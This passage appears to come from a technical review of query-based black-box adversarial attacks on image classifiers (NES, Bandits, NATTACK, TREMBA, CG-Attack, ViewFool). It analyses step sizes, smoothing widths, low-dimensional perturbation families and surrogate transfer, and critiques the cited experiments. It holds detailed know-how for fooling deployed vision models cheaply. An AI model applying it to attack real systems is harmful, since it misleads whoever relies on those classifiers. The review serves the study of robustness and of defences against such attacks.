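The best step size is η = m/[L_s(m + d + 1)], and the guaranteed reduction is m/(m + d + 1) times that of the best step along the exact gradient. This factor is the square of the cosine because a noisier estimate also forces the attacker to take shorter steps.

Lin and colleagues use this to work out how to divide a query budget. If an attacker can try K directions in total and uses m per update, the T = K/m updates together achieve K/(m + d + 1), which is largest at m = 1. They prove the same for several classes of functions and call it the "multi-query paradox", because the better estimates don't make up for the smaller number of updates. *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* (2026) reports a compatible result for one of its algorithms, whose total query count doesn't fall with a larger batch.

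The conclusion changes if one counts queries instead of directions. A single direction takes two queries, one at μ and one beside it, but several directions can share the query at μ, so m directions need only m + 1 queries. The guaranteed reduction per query is proportional to m/[(m + 1)(m + d + 1)], which is largest at m = √(d + 1), or about 55 directions for a CIFAR-10 image and 518 for an Inception-v3 image. The table applies this formula to a budget of 10,000 queries with d = 3,072, measuring progress in steps along the exact gradient.

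| Queries per update | Updates | Cosine | Guaranteed progress, in exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 33 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.2 |

Batch size hardly matters between 10 and 300 queries per update, which may be why published attacks use such different values. Measuring every coordinate takes 3,073 queries, so the same budget allows three exact steps. The best random scheme makes as much progress as those three steps. Under this worst-case guarantee, as in the theorem of Nesterov and Spokoiny, random directions have no real advantage.

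For the NES attack, the guarantee is far too pessimistic. It implies that the entire median attack, 230 rounds of 25 directions, makes only about 2% of the progress of one exact step. Exact-gradient attacks need more progress than that, since they took four to six queries even for the easier untargeted task in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Noise must therefore do much less harm on real networks than in the worst case. A natural explanation is that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, so most of the noise falls in directions where it does little harm. The relevant dimension is then the total curvature over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one of them, rather than d. *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?* sets its batch size by this ratio, up to a logarithmic factor, and obtains bounds that depend only weakly on d.

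The fine-tuning experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests the same thing. They used 1, 10 or 100 directions per step on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and larger batches consistently slowed progress for the same budget. With d in the hundreds of millions, K/(m + d + 1) is practically the same for all three batch sizes, so their formula predicts no visible difference. A much smaller effective dimension could explain the slowdown, but so could imperfectly tuned step sizes.

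Direct evidence on batch size in attacks is scarce. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) allowed each attack 10,000 queries. Their version of NES used one sample per update, while CMA-ES, which also learns the shape of its distribution, used 25 samples in each of 400 generations. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, NES succeeded on 4.2% of the images and CMA-ES on 77.1%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the larger population may explain the gap, but call for further tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. A batch of one also has no mean to subtract, so unless the program supplied another baseline, the overall level of the loss would have dominated the gradient estimate.

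All this assumes that the attacker wants to use as few queries as possible. If the model can process a whole batch at once, the time depends mostly on the number of updates, and larger batches help until m approaches d. Researchers who test their own network on a graphics processor are often in this position. In the table above, using 300 queries per update instead of 10 would give the same guaranteed progress in a thirtieth of the time. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model with up to 1,048,576 perturbations per update and found that pretraining needed large populations.

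If the model's answers are themselves noisy, it is better to query new directions than to repeat queries in the same ones, as in the label-only setting. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) derives a tighter error bound by using new directions.

### When σ is too large

In the linear formula, σ drops out once the constant level of the loss is removed. The width matters only because the loss isn't exactly linear, which favors a smaller σ, and because the model's answers aren't exact, which favors a larger one.

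Smoothing bias, which added 3σ² to the slope of z³ at zero, can grow with the number of coordinates d. For f(z) = z₁‖z‖², which equals z³ when d = 1, the true gradient at zero is 0, but the smoothed loss has a slope of (d + 2)σ² along the first coordinate. This slope is 0.27 with the NES attack's settings and 31 with NATTACK's.

Sarkar and colleagues prove a general version for growing dimension. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the estimated quantity converges to the local gradient, under mild conditions on the function. If σ shrinks at the rate 1/√d, higher derivatives such as the one in the example still have a finite effect. If it shrinks more slowly, the expected update grows without limit for some smooth functions. The threshold is 1/√d because a Gaussian sample lies about σ√d from the centre, so with a fixed σ the samples lie farther out as d grows.

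σ√d is 0.52 for the first attack and 5.5 for NATTACK, the latter measured in latent units. A theorem about limits can't be used to determine which regime a single network is in, but these values are consistent with NATTACK's much heavier smoothing. There is no formula for predicting how much smoothing will help, and Li and colleagues chose σ by grid search.

### When σ is too small

A narrow distribution produces small differences in the loss, and the estimator divides them by σ. Any error in the answers grows by the same factor. If each returned loss carries an independent error with standard deviation τ, the variance of the estimate gains a term

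τ² d/(σ² b),

which has the same form as the level term, except that no baseline can remove it. It equals the slope term when σ is about τ/‖g‖. Noise that a defender adds on purpose enters through this term, and rounding of the class scores has a similar effect. Rounding to four decimals causes an error of about 0.00003. With ‖g‖² = 10, as in the earlier example, this matters only for σ below about 0.00001. But at the start of a targeted attack the target probability may be so close to zero that its slope is a thousand times smaller, and then σ = 0.001 is already too narrow.

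If the attacker does want the local gradient, the two errors can be balanced. Suppose smoothing shifts the estimate by Aσ² for some constant A. The expected squared error that depends on σ is then A²σ⁴ + τ²d/(σ²b), and it is smallest when

σ⁶ = τ²d/(2A²b).

The best width σ changes slowly because of the sixth power. It is only ten times smaller when the answers are a thousand times more precise, and only 11% smaller when the batch is doubled.

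Rounding the input sets a separate limit. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. The NES attack's width of 0.001 is about a quarter of that spacing. If the attack starts from an ordinary photograph and the altered image is rounded back to 256 levels before the model sees it, a coordinate changes only when its noise exceeds half a level, or 1.96 standard deviations. Only about 5% of the coordinates then change, each by at least a full level. The estimator still multiplies the loss by the original noise, most of which never reached the model, so the cosine falls to about half its normal value.

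Below that width the search soon breaks down. At σ = 0.0005, only about 24 of the 268,203 coordinates would change in a typical query. At 0.0003, usually none would, so both members of a pair would be the same image and the estimated gradient would be zero. Experiments that pass unrounded numbers to the network aren't subject to this limit, so a σ that works there may fail on a model that accepts only image files.

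## Choosing the family of distributions

The noise in a batch estimate grows with the number of coordinates the attack searches over, and an ImageNet photograph has hundreds of thousands of them. The attacker can reduce this noise by choosing a family of distributions with fewer parameters, such as one that draws a coarse pattern and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. However, these distributions may not be able to produce any perturbation that fools the model.

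### When fewer parameters help

Suppose the attacker searches over k numbers w instead of all d coordinates and turns them into a perturbation with a fixed linear rule, δ = Aw, where the columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1. Every estimate then points somewhere in the k-dimensional space that the columns span. Let g be the gradient of the loss and ρ the cosine between g and the closest direction in that space, so that ρ² is the share of g's squared length that the family captures. For a linear loss and m independent directions per batch, the cosine between the estimate and g is approximately

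cos ≈ ρ √(m/(m + k + 1)),

which is the earlier formula with k in place of d, multiplied by ρ.

When m is much smaller than k, this beats a search over the full image only if ρ² is larger than about k/d, meaning that the family captures more than its proportional share of the gradient. A random k-dimensional subspace captures a share of k/d on average, so searching in one gains nothing, because the usable part of the gradient shrinks along with the noise.

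That condition is fairly easy to meet for an Inception-v3 image and the 25 directions of the NES attack. The full image gives a cosine of about 0.01.

| Coarse grid | Parameters k | Cosine if ρ = 1 | Smallest ρ that beats the full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 × 3 | 7,500 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 16 × 16 × 3 | 768 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A higher cosine brings the attack to the best perturbation in the family sooner, but more queries cannot take it beyond that perturbation. For example, a family might have to change all 36 pixels of a 6 × 6 square in one colour channel by the same amount, where the loss is equally steep in every pixel. If all 36 slopes have the same sign, the shared change reduces the loss as much as changing each pixel independently would. If 24 have one sign and 12 the other, the best shared change achieves a third of that reduction. With random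 signs, it achieves about 13% on average.

An attack on an undefended network can succeed despite losses of this size. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) changed 1,000 ImageNet images in a single step of 0.05 per coordinate, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. For a linear loss, such a step achieves 20% of the largest possible reduction on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. A model that can be fooled only with most of the available reduction would be much harder to attack with a restricted family.

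### Coarse grids, tiles and cosine waves

On ImageNet, NATTACK enlarges its 32 × 32 × 3 grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. Tiling is simpler because it gives every pixel in a square tile the same value. Both methods assume that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

*Prior Convictions*, usually called the Bandits paper, tests this assumption for tiles. Ilyas and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet images, averaged each image's gradient within square tiles, and measured the cosine between the averaged gradient and the original. Averaging within tiles projects the gradient onto the space of tiled perturbations, so this cosine is exactly ρ. It stayed relatively high even for large tiles. They chose tiles of 6 × 6 pixels for their attack, which cuts the number of parameters by a factor of about 36.

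A cosine transform writes each colour channel as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine checkerboards. In a channel of n × n pixels, the wave with frequencies (j₁, j₂) has the value

cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/n] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/n]

at pixel (i₁, i₂). The attacker keeps only the rn × rn waves with the lowest frequencies, searches over their amplitudes, and converts the result back to pixels. The waves are perpendicular, so with suitable scaling they fit the formula above.

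The supplement to *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2022) reports how CG-Attack performs as r falls. CG-Attack adds a neural network trained on surrogate models. The table gives success rates and mean queries per success for untargeted attacks on a ResNet. The parameter counts assume the usual ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels.

| r | CIFAR-10 parameters | CIFAR-10 result | ImageNet parameters | ImageNet result |
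|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 100%, 82 queries | 150,528 | 73.2%, 973 queries |
| 0.5 | 768 | 84.2%, 288 queries | 37,632 | 80.5%, 597 queries |
| 0.25 | 192 | 61.3%, 897 queries | 9,408 | 95.4%, 373 queries |
| 0.125 | 48 | not reported | 2,352 | 97.3%, 210 queries |

The other three target networks on each data set follow the same pattern: dropping high frequencies helps on ImageNet and hurts on CIFAR-10. The best setting on both data sets leaves two to three thousand parameters. These results fit the trade-off between noise and loss of good perturbations, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers trained a separate network for each value of r, so the results also depend on how well each of those networks learned its task.

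### A few values per pixel

A family can also restrict each pixel to a fixed set of changes. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, Li and Chen (2020) give every pixel its own table of probabilities over 2N + 1 evenly spaced brightness changes from −ε to ε. All three colour channels of a pixel change by the same amount. With N = 1, the choices are −ε, 0 and ε.

This family has as many parameters as the image has coordinates. An Inception-v3 image has 299 × 299 pixels, and three logits for each pixel make 268,203 parameters. (Li and Chen also use tiles of 2 × 2 pixels, which cuts the number to about a quarter.) The family does restrict the set of perturbations, since it allows no values between 0 and ±ε. For a linear loss, the best perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball moves every coordinate to one of its limits, so the family leaves out little that an attacker would want, apart from changes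 of colour.

The attack's update is only loosely a score-function step, and in practice the method mixes REINFORCE with random search. Each round uses one query, and the baseline is the lowest loss found so far, so the update makes the drawn values less likely unless their loss is a new low. To reduce noise, the attack redraws only 1% of the pixels each round, in a square block, and copies the rest from the best perturbation so far. The image sent to the model is therefore not a draw from the search distribution, and the product of loss and score is no longer an unbiased estimate of ∇J. The printed gradient also includes only the factor 1 − p for the value drawn and omits the −p for the other values.

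Li and Chen tested the discrete family on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 and a loss that also penalises visible distortion. With N = 1, the attack succeeded on every image and needed a mean of 401 queries. Finer steps needed more queries, 520 at N = 2 and 673 at N = 12, and succeeded slightly less often. A Gaussian in the same set-up also succeeded on every image and needed 426 queries, so the discrete family saved few queries.

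The discrete family reduced the distortion. One minus the structural similarity index, a standard measure of damage to an image's structure, was 0.076, compared with 0.118 for the Gaussian, and a measure of colour difference was 0.74, compared with 5.94. Li and Chen attribute this to the freedom of each pixel's distribution to take any shape. Another possible reason is that the colour channels share one value, since equal changes in red, green and blue mostly alter brightness. If the Gaussian noise varied between channels, that alone could account for much of the colour difference. The pixels in the discrete family are still independent of each other, so it can't represent patterns in which distant pixels have to change together.

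### Why a decoder needs no derivative

Interpolation, tiling and cosine waves are linear maps chosen by hand. The map can also be a neural network, called a decoder, that turns a short latent vector z into a full-size perturbation. If D is the decoder and the attack draws z from a Gaussian with mean μ, the smoothed objective is

J(μ) = ∫ f(x + ε tanh D(z)) N(z|μ, σ²I) dz,

and its gradient is

∇μ J = E[f(x + ε tanh D(z)) (z − μ)/σ²].

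Only the Gaussian density depends on μ. The decoder D, like NATTACK's tanh map, counts as part of the loss, so the attack has to run D but never differentiate it.

A small example shows why the estimate doesn't need the decoder's derivative. Let the latent vector be a single number z, let the decoder return the two pixel changes (z, 2z), and let the loss be minus their sum, −3z. The slope with respect to z is −3, which the chain rule would get by combining the loss's slopes with the decoder's. With μ = 0, σ = 0.1 and the mirrored samples z = 0.1 and z = −0.1, the losses are −0.3 and 0.3, and the estimate is [(−0.3)(1) + (0.3)(−1)]/(2 × 0.1) = −3. Each sample passes through the decoder before its loss is measured, so the difference between the losses includes the decoder's effect.

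Taking the score in the latent space, with the decoder held fixed, avoids two problems with writing the search distribution as a density over images. First, transforming a density through a map requires the determinant of the map's Jacobian. Second, a decoder that maps a few hundred numbers to a whole image gives no density over images, because its outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Learning the decoder's weights from the score function as well would require a density that depends on those weights.

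### A better starting point

Knowledge from other images or models can also improve where the search begins. Li and colleagues run NATTACK on many training images, collect the adversarial examples it finds, and train a regression network to predict the offset between an image's starting point and its adversarial example in latent space. The network is an adapted segmentation model whose output has the size of the 32 × 32 × 3 grid. The network's prediction for a new image sets the initial mean μ, while the search distribution and the update stay the same.

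They tested this on ImageNet against a defence that randomly resizes and pads its input, with about 100 images and 40 samples per round. Adding the network cut the mean time per successful attack from 70.8 to 48.2 seconds and raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9%. The comparison of times may understate the network's advantage, because the version with the network succeeded on more images, presumably including harder ones. But the times leave out the work of first attacking all the training images, which is worthwhile only for someone who attacks many images. With so few test images, the gain in success rate is only about two standard errors.

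### Two priors for the gradient

Bandits uses prior knowledge about the gradient that doesn't require a surrogate model. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues start from the claim that the NES estimate is already about as good as possible if the gradient could be any vector. To support this, they bound the difference between NES and least squares, which is equivalent to the projection that Lin and colleagues use. The bound is too weak to support the claim. For 100 queries and 300,000 coordinates, it limits the difference between the two estimators' inner products with the gradient to 1.25‖g‖², but this difference can never exceed ‖g‖². The conclusion is still right, because with so few directions projection gains almost nothing over averaging, so any large improvement has to come from knowing something about the gradient in advance.

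The image prior is the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which Bandits uses through tiling. The time prior is the similarity of successive gradients. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack, so an attack that estimates each gradient from scratch discards most of the information from earlier steps.

Bandits therefore keeps a running guess v of the gradient of the classification loss, which an untargeted attack tries to raise. In the version for ℓ2 limits, one round goes like this:

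1. Draw a noise vector u and form two variations of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Query the model at the current image shifted slightly along each of them.
3. Multiply the difference between the two losses by u, scale it, and add it to v.
4. Move the image a fixed distance along v.

(The printed pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would turn v away from the gradient.) The name comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices where a player sees only the loss from the option chosen.

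For a linear loss, v cancels out of the difference in step 3, which leaves a multiple of (g·u)u, the estimate from a single mirrored pair. The guess v is then the sum of all estimates so far, so the time prior amounts to momentum that never decays, combined with the smallest possible batch. For ℓ∞ limits, a different update makes each coordinate of v the hyperbolic tangent of such a sum, which keeps the coordinate between −1 and 1.

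Ilyas and colleagues compared the two priors with the NES attack by running untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts below are means over the images on which NES succeeded, so all three rows cover the same images.

| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Queries, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
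| Time prior | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Time and image priors | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

The time prior reduces the queries by 30% under the ℓ∞ limit and 18% under the ℓ2 limit. Tiling, the image prior, then reduces the remaining queries by 42% and 59%, a larger proportional reduction in both cases. Tiling also reduces the number of parameters 36-fold, but the queries fall by much less because a tiled perturbation captures only part of the gradient and the time prior has already averaged away some of the noise that tiling would remove.

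Bandits doesn't always outperform NES. With settings tuned on Inception-v3, it failed more often than NES on a VGG16 network under the ℓ2 limit (17.2% against 11.6%) and used almost the same number of queries on the images where NES succeeded.

### Learning the map from a surrogate

Smoothness is a property of images in general, whereas a decoder trained on a surrogate model can learn which patterns confuse classifiers. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* introduced this idea in an attack called TREMBA. TREMBA assumes full access to a pretrained model other than the target, as *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, points out.

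Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, train an encoder E and a decoder D together. E compresses the image x into a short vector z, and D expands z into the perturbation ε tanh D(z), which always satisfies the ℓ∞ limit. They train both networks to lower a surrogate model's margin loss on the perturbed images until the surrogate is wrong by a margin κ. A larger κ should make the perturbations more likely to fool other models.

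TREMBA attacks a new model by starting at z = E(x) and running NES on z, with the decoder fixed and no projection. Both the starting point and the family of distributions therefore come from the surrogate. Huang and Zhang's tests on MNIST help separate the effects of the two. They compare TREMBA with plain NES, with NES started from an adversarial example for the surrogate, and with AutoZOOM, an attack whose decoder learned only to reconstruct images. The numbers are mean queries for untargeted attacks. If a method has a lower success rate than the best method, the shortfall is counted as attacks that used the limit of 50,000 queries.

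| Attack | ConvNet1 | ConvNet2 | FCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 4,380 | 5,428 | 1,183 |
| NES with a surrogate start | 2,113 | 4,691 | 818 |
| Decoder that reconstructs images (AutoZOOM) | 5,874 | 2,645 | 823 |
| Decoder that fools the surrogate (TREMBA) | 1,064 | 1,359 | 470 |

The surrogate has the same architecture as ConvNet1 but different weights, so ConvNet2 and FCNet are better tests of transfer. On ConvNet2, the starting point alone saves only 14% of the queries, while TREMBA saves 75%, so most of TREMBA's advantage there must come from the learned family. TREMBA's decoder also beats AutoZOOM's on all three networks, and AutoZOOM does worse than plain NES on ConvNet1 even though it searches over fewer parameters. These results are consistent with the idea that the share of useful directions in a family matters more than the family's size.

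Huang and Zhang offer a more geometric explanation, in which adversarial perturbations are concentrated in small regions of pixel space and the decoder spreads them out, which makes them easier for a search to find. The MNIST results are consistent with this but don't test it. On networks trained to resist attacks, Huang and Zhang report about 10% higher success rates and less than half the queries of other black-box attacks, so the learned patterns also help when fooling the model takes a larger share of the available reduction.

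AdvFlow (Dolatabadi and colleagues) learns its map from images rather than from a classifier. It uses a normalising flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic images through invertible steps, and searches over the flow's latent Gaussian. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, say that AdvFlow assumes clean and adversarial images have similar distributions. In their CIFAR-10 tests, AdvFlow needed somewhat more queries than NATTACK for untargeted attacks but far fewer for targeted ones.

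### CG-Attack: a distribution learned on surrogates

Feng and colleagues' CG-Attack learns the whole distribution of perturbations from surrogates. Its flow takes the image x as a second input, so each image gets its own distribution. They condition the flow on the image because most adversarial perturbations don't carry over from one image to another, which they confirm in the supplement with random perturbations for 100 CIFAR-10 images.

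The flow draws standard normal noise z₀, shifts and stretches it into z = μ + σ ⊙ z₀, and maps z to a perturbation η with an invertible network whose weights are φ. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.) Because every step is invertible, the density of η has an exact formula:

log P(η|x) = log N(z₀|0, I) + Σ log |det ∂(inverse step)|,

with one determinant for each step. The architecture keeps these determinants cheap to compute. Unlike TREMBA's decoder, the flow doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, since an invertible map needs as many inputs as outputs. On CIFAR-10 the latent vector has all 3,072 coordinates, and on ImageNet CG-Attack uses the low-frequency cosine waves described above.

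Training needs a target for the flow to imitate. Collecting millions of adversarial examples would be slow, so Feng and colleagues define the target through an energy, a function that assigns lower values to better perturbations:

P_E(η|x) ∝ exp(−λ L(η, x)).

L is the margin loss, which is zero for any perturbation within the allowed ball that fools the model and infinite for any perturbation outside the ball. All successful perturbations therefore have the same target density, and failed ones have a lower density. With λ = 20, the paper's setting for CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a loss of 0.1 has 14% of the density of a successful one, and a perturbation with a loss of 0.5 has about 0.005%.

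One training step then works as follows:

1. Draw 32 noise vectors for an image and let the flow turn them into perturbations.
2. Compute their average margin loss on three surrogate models.
3. Change φ, μ and σ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the flow.

Step 3 uses the gradient of the surrogates' loss with respect to the perturbation. The pathwise gradient is available here because the attacker has full access to the surrogates. The attacker never has to compute the target's unknown normalising constant, because it only rescales the gradient for each image.

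In theory, this direction of the divergence heavily penalizes a flow for missing any region of successful perturbations, but training estimates the divergence from the flow's own samples, each weighted by the ratio of target density to flow density. If the flow never samples a region, training cannot correct for missing it. The trained flow may therefore cover only some of the perturbations that fool the surrogates, although that may be enough for an attack.

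To attack a new model, CG-Attack keeps φ fixed, starts μ at its value from the surrogates, and sets σ to 1. In each round, it draws 20 perturbations from the flow, queries the model with them, and stops if one succeeds. Otherwise it updates μ and σ with the evolution strategy CMA-ES. On CIFAR-10, the attack learns the 6,144 entries of μ and σ from queries and takes the rest of the parameters from the surrogates.

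Feng and colleagues base this division on the assumption that flows for different classifiers have nearly the same φ and differ mainly in μ and σ. As evidence, the supplement reports a symmetric divergence of 48 to 91 between a flow trained on the target and one trained on the surrogates, compared with 225 to 387 after adding small random noise to the flow's weights. These results support the idea that the flows are related, but they measure differences between whole distributions, not between values of φ. Even at a divergence of 48, one could usually tell from a single sample which flow produced it.

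### How much of the single query is transfer?

For untargeted attacks on four undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Feng and colleagues report success rates of 99.9% to 100% and a median of one query. So for at least half of the images, the first perturbation drawn from the surrogates' distribution worked, and the attack found it without searching or using feedback from the target.

The supplement reports how often a single draw from the transferred flow fools each target. The last column below is calculated from the other columns, assuming that the attack's first query succeeds as often as this single draw.

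| Target | Success of one draw | Success with search | Mean queries | Mean for images that need a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 74.9% | 100% | 81.6 | about 320 |
| DenseNet | 84.1% | 100% | 43.3 | about 270 |
| VGG | 84.5% | 99.9% | 56.4 | about 360 |
| PyramidNet | 92.1% | 100% | 30.1 | about 370 |

Transfer succeeds on 75% to 92% of the images, and search succeeds on nearly all the rest with roughly 300 queries each. The paper's mean query counts therefore depend mostly on how many images need a search. PyramidNet has the lowest mean of the four networks, even though its images that needed a search took the most queries each.

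This is also why the choice of search algorithm makes little difference. Replacing CMA-ES with NES left the median at one query on all four networks, and the means ranged from 58 to 85.

The experiments don't show whether the flow transfers better than simpler methods would. None of the ten attacks compared is a plain transfer attack, which would compute one adversarial example on the same three surrogates and try it on the target. Without that control, the single-draw success rates may be due to having three good surrogates trained on the same data as the target, rather than to the flow.

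Another experiment is meant to show that re-learning only μ and σ is best. On the ResNet, also re-learning the first layer of the flow raised the median from 1 query to 61, and re-learning all of φ raised it to 421 and lowered the success rate to 85.2%. But if those runs had started from the transferred weights, their first draw would still have succeeded on about three-quarters of the images, and the median would have stayed at 1. They must have started from other weights, probably ones that had not been trained on the surrogates. If so, the experiment shows the value of the transferred weights but provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning them would help.

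Transfer contributes much less to targeted attacks. When the target class was "airplane", the median number of queries on the four CIFAR-10 networks rose to between 421 and 621, so the first draw rarely succeeded. On ImageNet, untargeted attacks needed a median of 21 queries on three networks and 1 on the fourth. Judging by these medians, the attack seems to send one perturbation first and then batches of 20, though this isn't in the published pseudocode.

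### Surrogates trained on other data

In those tests, the surrogates and the target were trained on the same images, which gives the attacker a considerable advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with disjoint training data. In the first version, they split the images of each class in half and trained the surrogates on one half and the target on the other. In the second, they split the classes, so that the surrogates and the target had none in common. The table gives the mean number of queries, with medians in brackets.

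| Target | Same data | Disjoint images | Disjoint classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.6 (1) | 123.4 (21) | 103.5 (21) |
| DenseNet | 43.3 (1) | 88.5 (1) | 132.3 (21) |
| VGG | 56.4 (1) | 127.9 (41) | 136.8 (21) |
| PyramidNet | 30.1 (1) | 61.1 (1) | 109.6 (21) |

The success rate stayed above 98% throughout. With disjoint classes, a median of 21 means that the first draw failed on at least half of the images, but one batch of 20 was usually enough to find a working perturbation. The flow evidently learned something about fooling classifiers that doesn't depend on the particular labels.

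Worse transfer explains only part of the increase in queries, because the split also changes the target's task by training it on half of the classes. Attacks that use no surrogate needed different numbers of queries too. On the ResNet, the mean for NES rose from 169 to 251 queries with disjoint classes, while the mean for NATTACK fell from 767 to 607.

Both halves also come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs gathered and labelled in one way, so an attacker who knew nothing about the target's training data would face a larger mismatch. Even within CIFAR-10, a difference in training method matters more than the split. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, CG-Attack succeeded on 58.5% of the images with ordinary surrogates, using a median of 371 queries, and on 64.3% with surrogates trained in the same way as the target, using a median of 341.

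## Whether the attack learns a distribution or only its centre

CG-Attack adjusts both the centre and the widths of its Gaussian for each image, but NATTACK adjusts only the centre. Li and colleagues present NATTACK as a way to learn the distribution of an image's adversarial examples, and they list both the mean μ and the variance σ² as unknowns. However, they choose σ by grid search and use the same value for every image, and their algorithm returns only μ.

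### Why expected loss favours a single point

The expected loss E[f] can't fall below the minimum of f on S. A point mass, which is a distribution that always returns the same image, reaches that minimum if that image minimises f on S. Minimising expected loss alone therefore doesn't keep the distribution spread out, and if σ isn't fixed, it can shrink towards zero.

In one dimension, the slope of the smoothed objective with respect to the width is

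dJ/dσ = σ E[f″(μ + σu)],

so the update narrows the distribution where the loss curves upwards on average, as it does at the bottom of a valley, and widens it where the loss curves downwards. Take the step-shaped loss with its threshold at 1. At μ = 0 the search gains by widening, since J falls from 0.84 at σ = 1 to 0.69 at σ = 2. At μ = 2 it gains by narrowing, since J falls from 0.16 at σ = 1 to 0.02 at σ = 0.5. This is good behaviour for an attacker who wants one adversarial image. It is a defect only for someone who wants the distribution itself.

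The argument has a gap when f has many minimisers. NATTACK's margin loss is 0 for every misclassified image, so a wide distribution over misclassified images has the same expected loss as a point mass on one of them. Collapse is a more serious problem with cross-entropy (minus the log-probability of the correct class), which keeps changing as the model becomes more confidently wrong.

Fixing σ doesn't guarantee varied images either, because of the clipping. With a radius of 0.031, a mid-grey pixel reaches its upper limit at a latent value of about 0.06. If its mean drifts to 0.36, three standard deviations further, about 99.9% of the samples give the pixel the same brightness. Once most pixels are in this state, the samples are practically one image, although σ is still 0.1. If the mean kept moving in one direction at the typical 0.005 per round, it would drift this far in about 70 rounds,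 well within the limit of 600.

### What an entropy term does

The usual remedy is to reward spread directly. The entropy of a density, H(π) = −E[log π(z)], is high when the density is spread out and falls without limit as it shrinks to a point. The search then minimises

E[f(z)] − λ H(π),

where the weight λ sets how much expected loss the attacker will give up for a wider distribution.

For a Gaussian with width σ in one dimension, H is log σ plus a constant. If the loss is ½cz², the best width is σ = √(λ/c). With λ = 0.01, that is 0.1 for a gently curved loss (c = 1) and 0.01 for a sharply curved one (c = 100), so the learned width now reflects the curvature of the loss. The expected loss is λ/2 above the minimum, whatever the curvature. This excess adds up over coordinates. At λ = 0.01 it is 0.03 for six coordinates and about 15 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, so the same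 λ can be negligible or overwhelming depending on the number of coordinates.

If the search could use any density on S, the best one would be π*(z) ∝ exp(−f(z)/λ), because the objective equals λ KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. CG-Attack's training target has the same form, with 1/20 as the weight, but its training uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. KL(π‖π*) penalises samples that land where π* is low and hardly penalises missing a region where π* is high, so a single Gaussian tends to cover one region of adversarial examples and miss the others.

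### The target entropy in RIBA

RIBA, the attack modelled on reinforcement learning, adjusts the weight of its entropy term during the attack to bring the entropy to a chosen target. A common rule in robotics sets the target to minus the number of dimensions, which would be −3,072 here. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* uses −3, which is minus the number of colour channels. In the ablation described earlier, the attack had 100% success with both targets, but it needed a mean of 107 queries with −3 and 306 with −3,072.

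The target of −3 gives the wider distribution. If all coordinates have the same width, an entropy of −3 means σ ≈ 0.24 and an entropy of −3,072 means σ ≈ 0.09, before the tanh and the scaling to the allowed radius. The number of channels probably doesn't affect the result, since any target between −30 and 30 would give the same width to within about 1%.

The ablation shows that a search held at the narrower width takes almost three times as many queries. Because it tests only two values, it doesn't show which target is best, or whether a target is better than fixing σ at 0.24. As in the test of the logarithm, tuning the other settings around the better option may also have widened the gap.

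### A distribution over camera positions

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) learns both the mean and the widths with score-function gradients, in a problem small enough to show what the entropy weight trades off. It searches for camera viewpoints from which a classifier mislabels an object, rather than changing pixels. A viewpoint v has three rotation angles and three shifts. The search draws u from a Gaussian with a separate mean and width for each of these six parameters, then maps u to v with a scaled tanh that keeps v within fixed ranges.

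A neural radiance field, a network trained on photographs of an object to render it from new angles, turns each viewpoint into an image for the classifier. The rendering is differentiable, but back-propagating through one 400 × 400 image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. The attack therefore uses the score-function gradient for the classification loss, which needs only forward passes. For the entropy it uses the pathwise gradient, since the density's formula is known. The printed update for the widths gives the entropy term a minus sign, which would narrow the distribution as λ grows. This is presumably a misprint, because the measured spreads widen. Each search takes 100 updates with 50 samples each, or 5,000 renderings.

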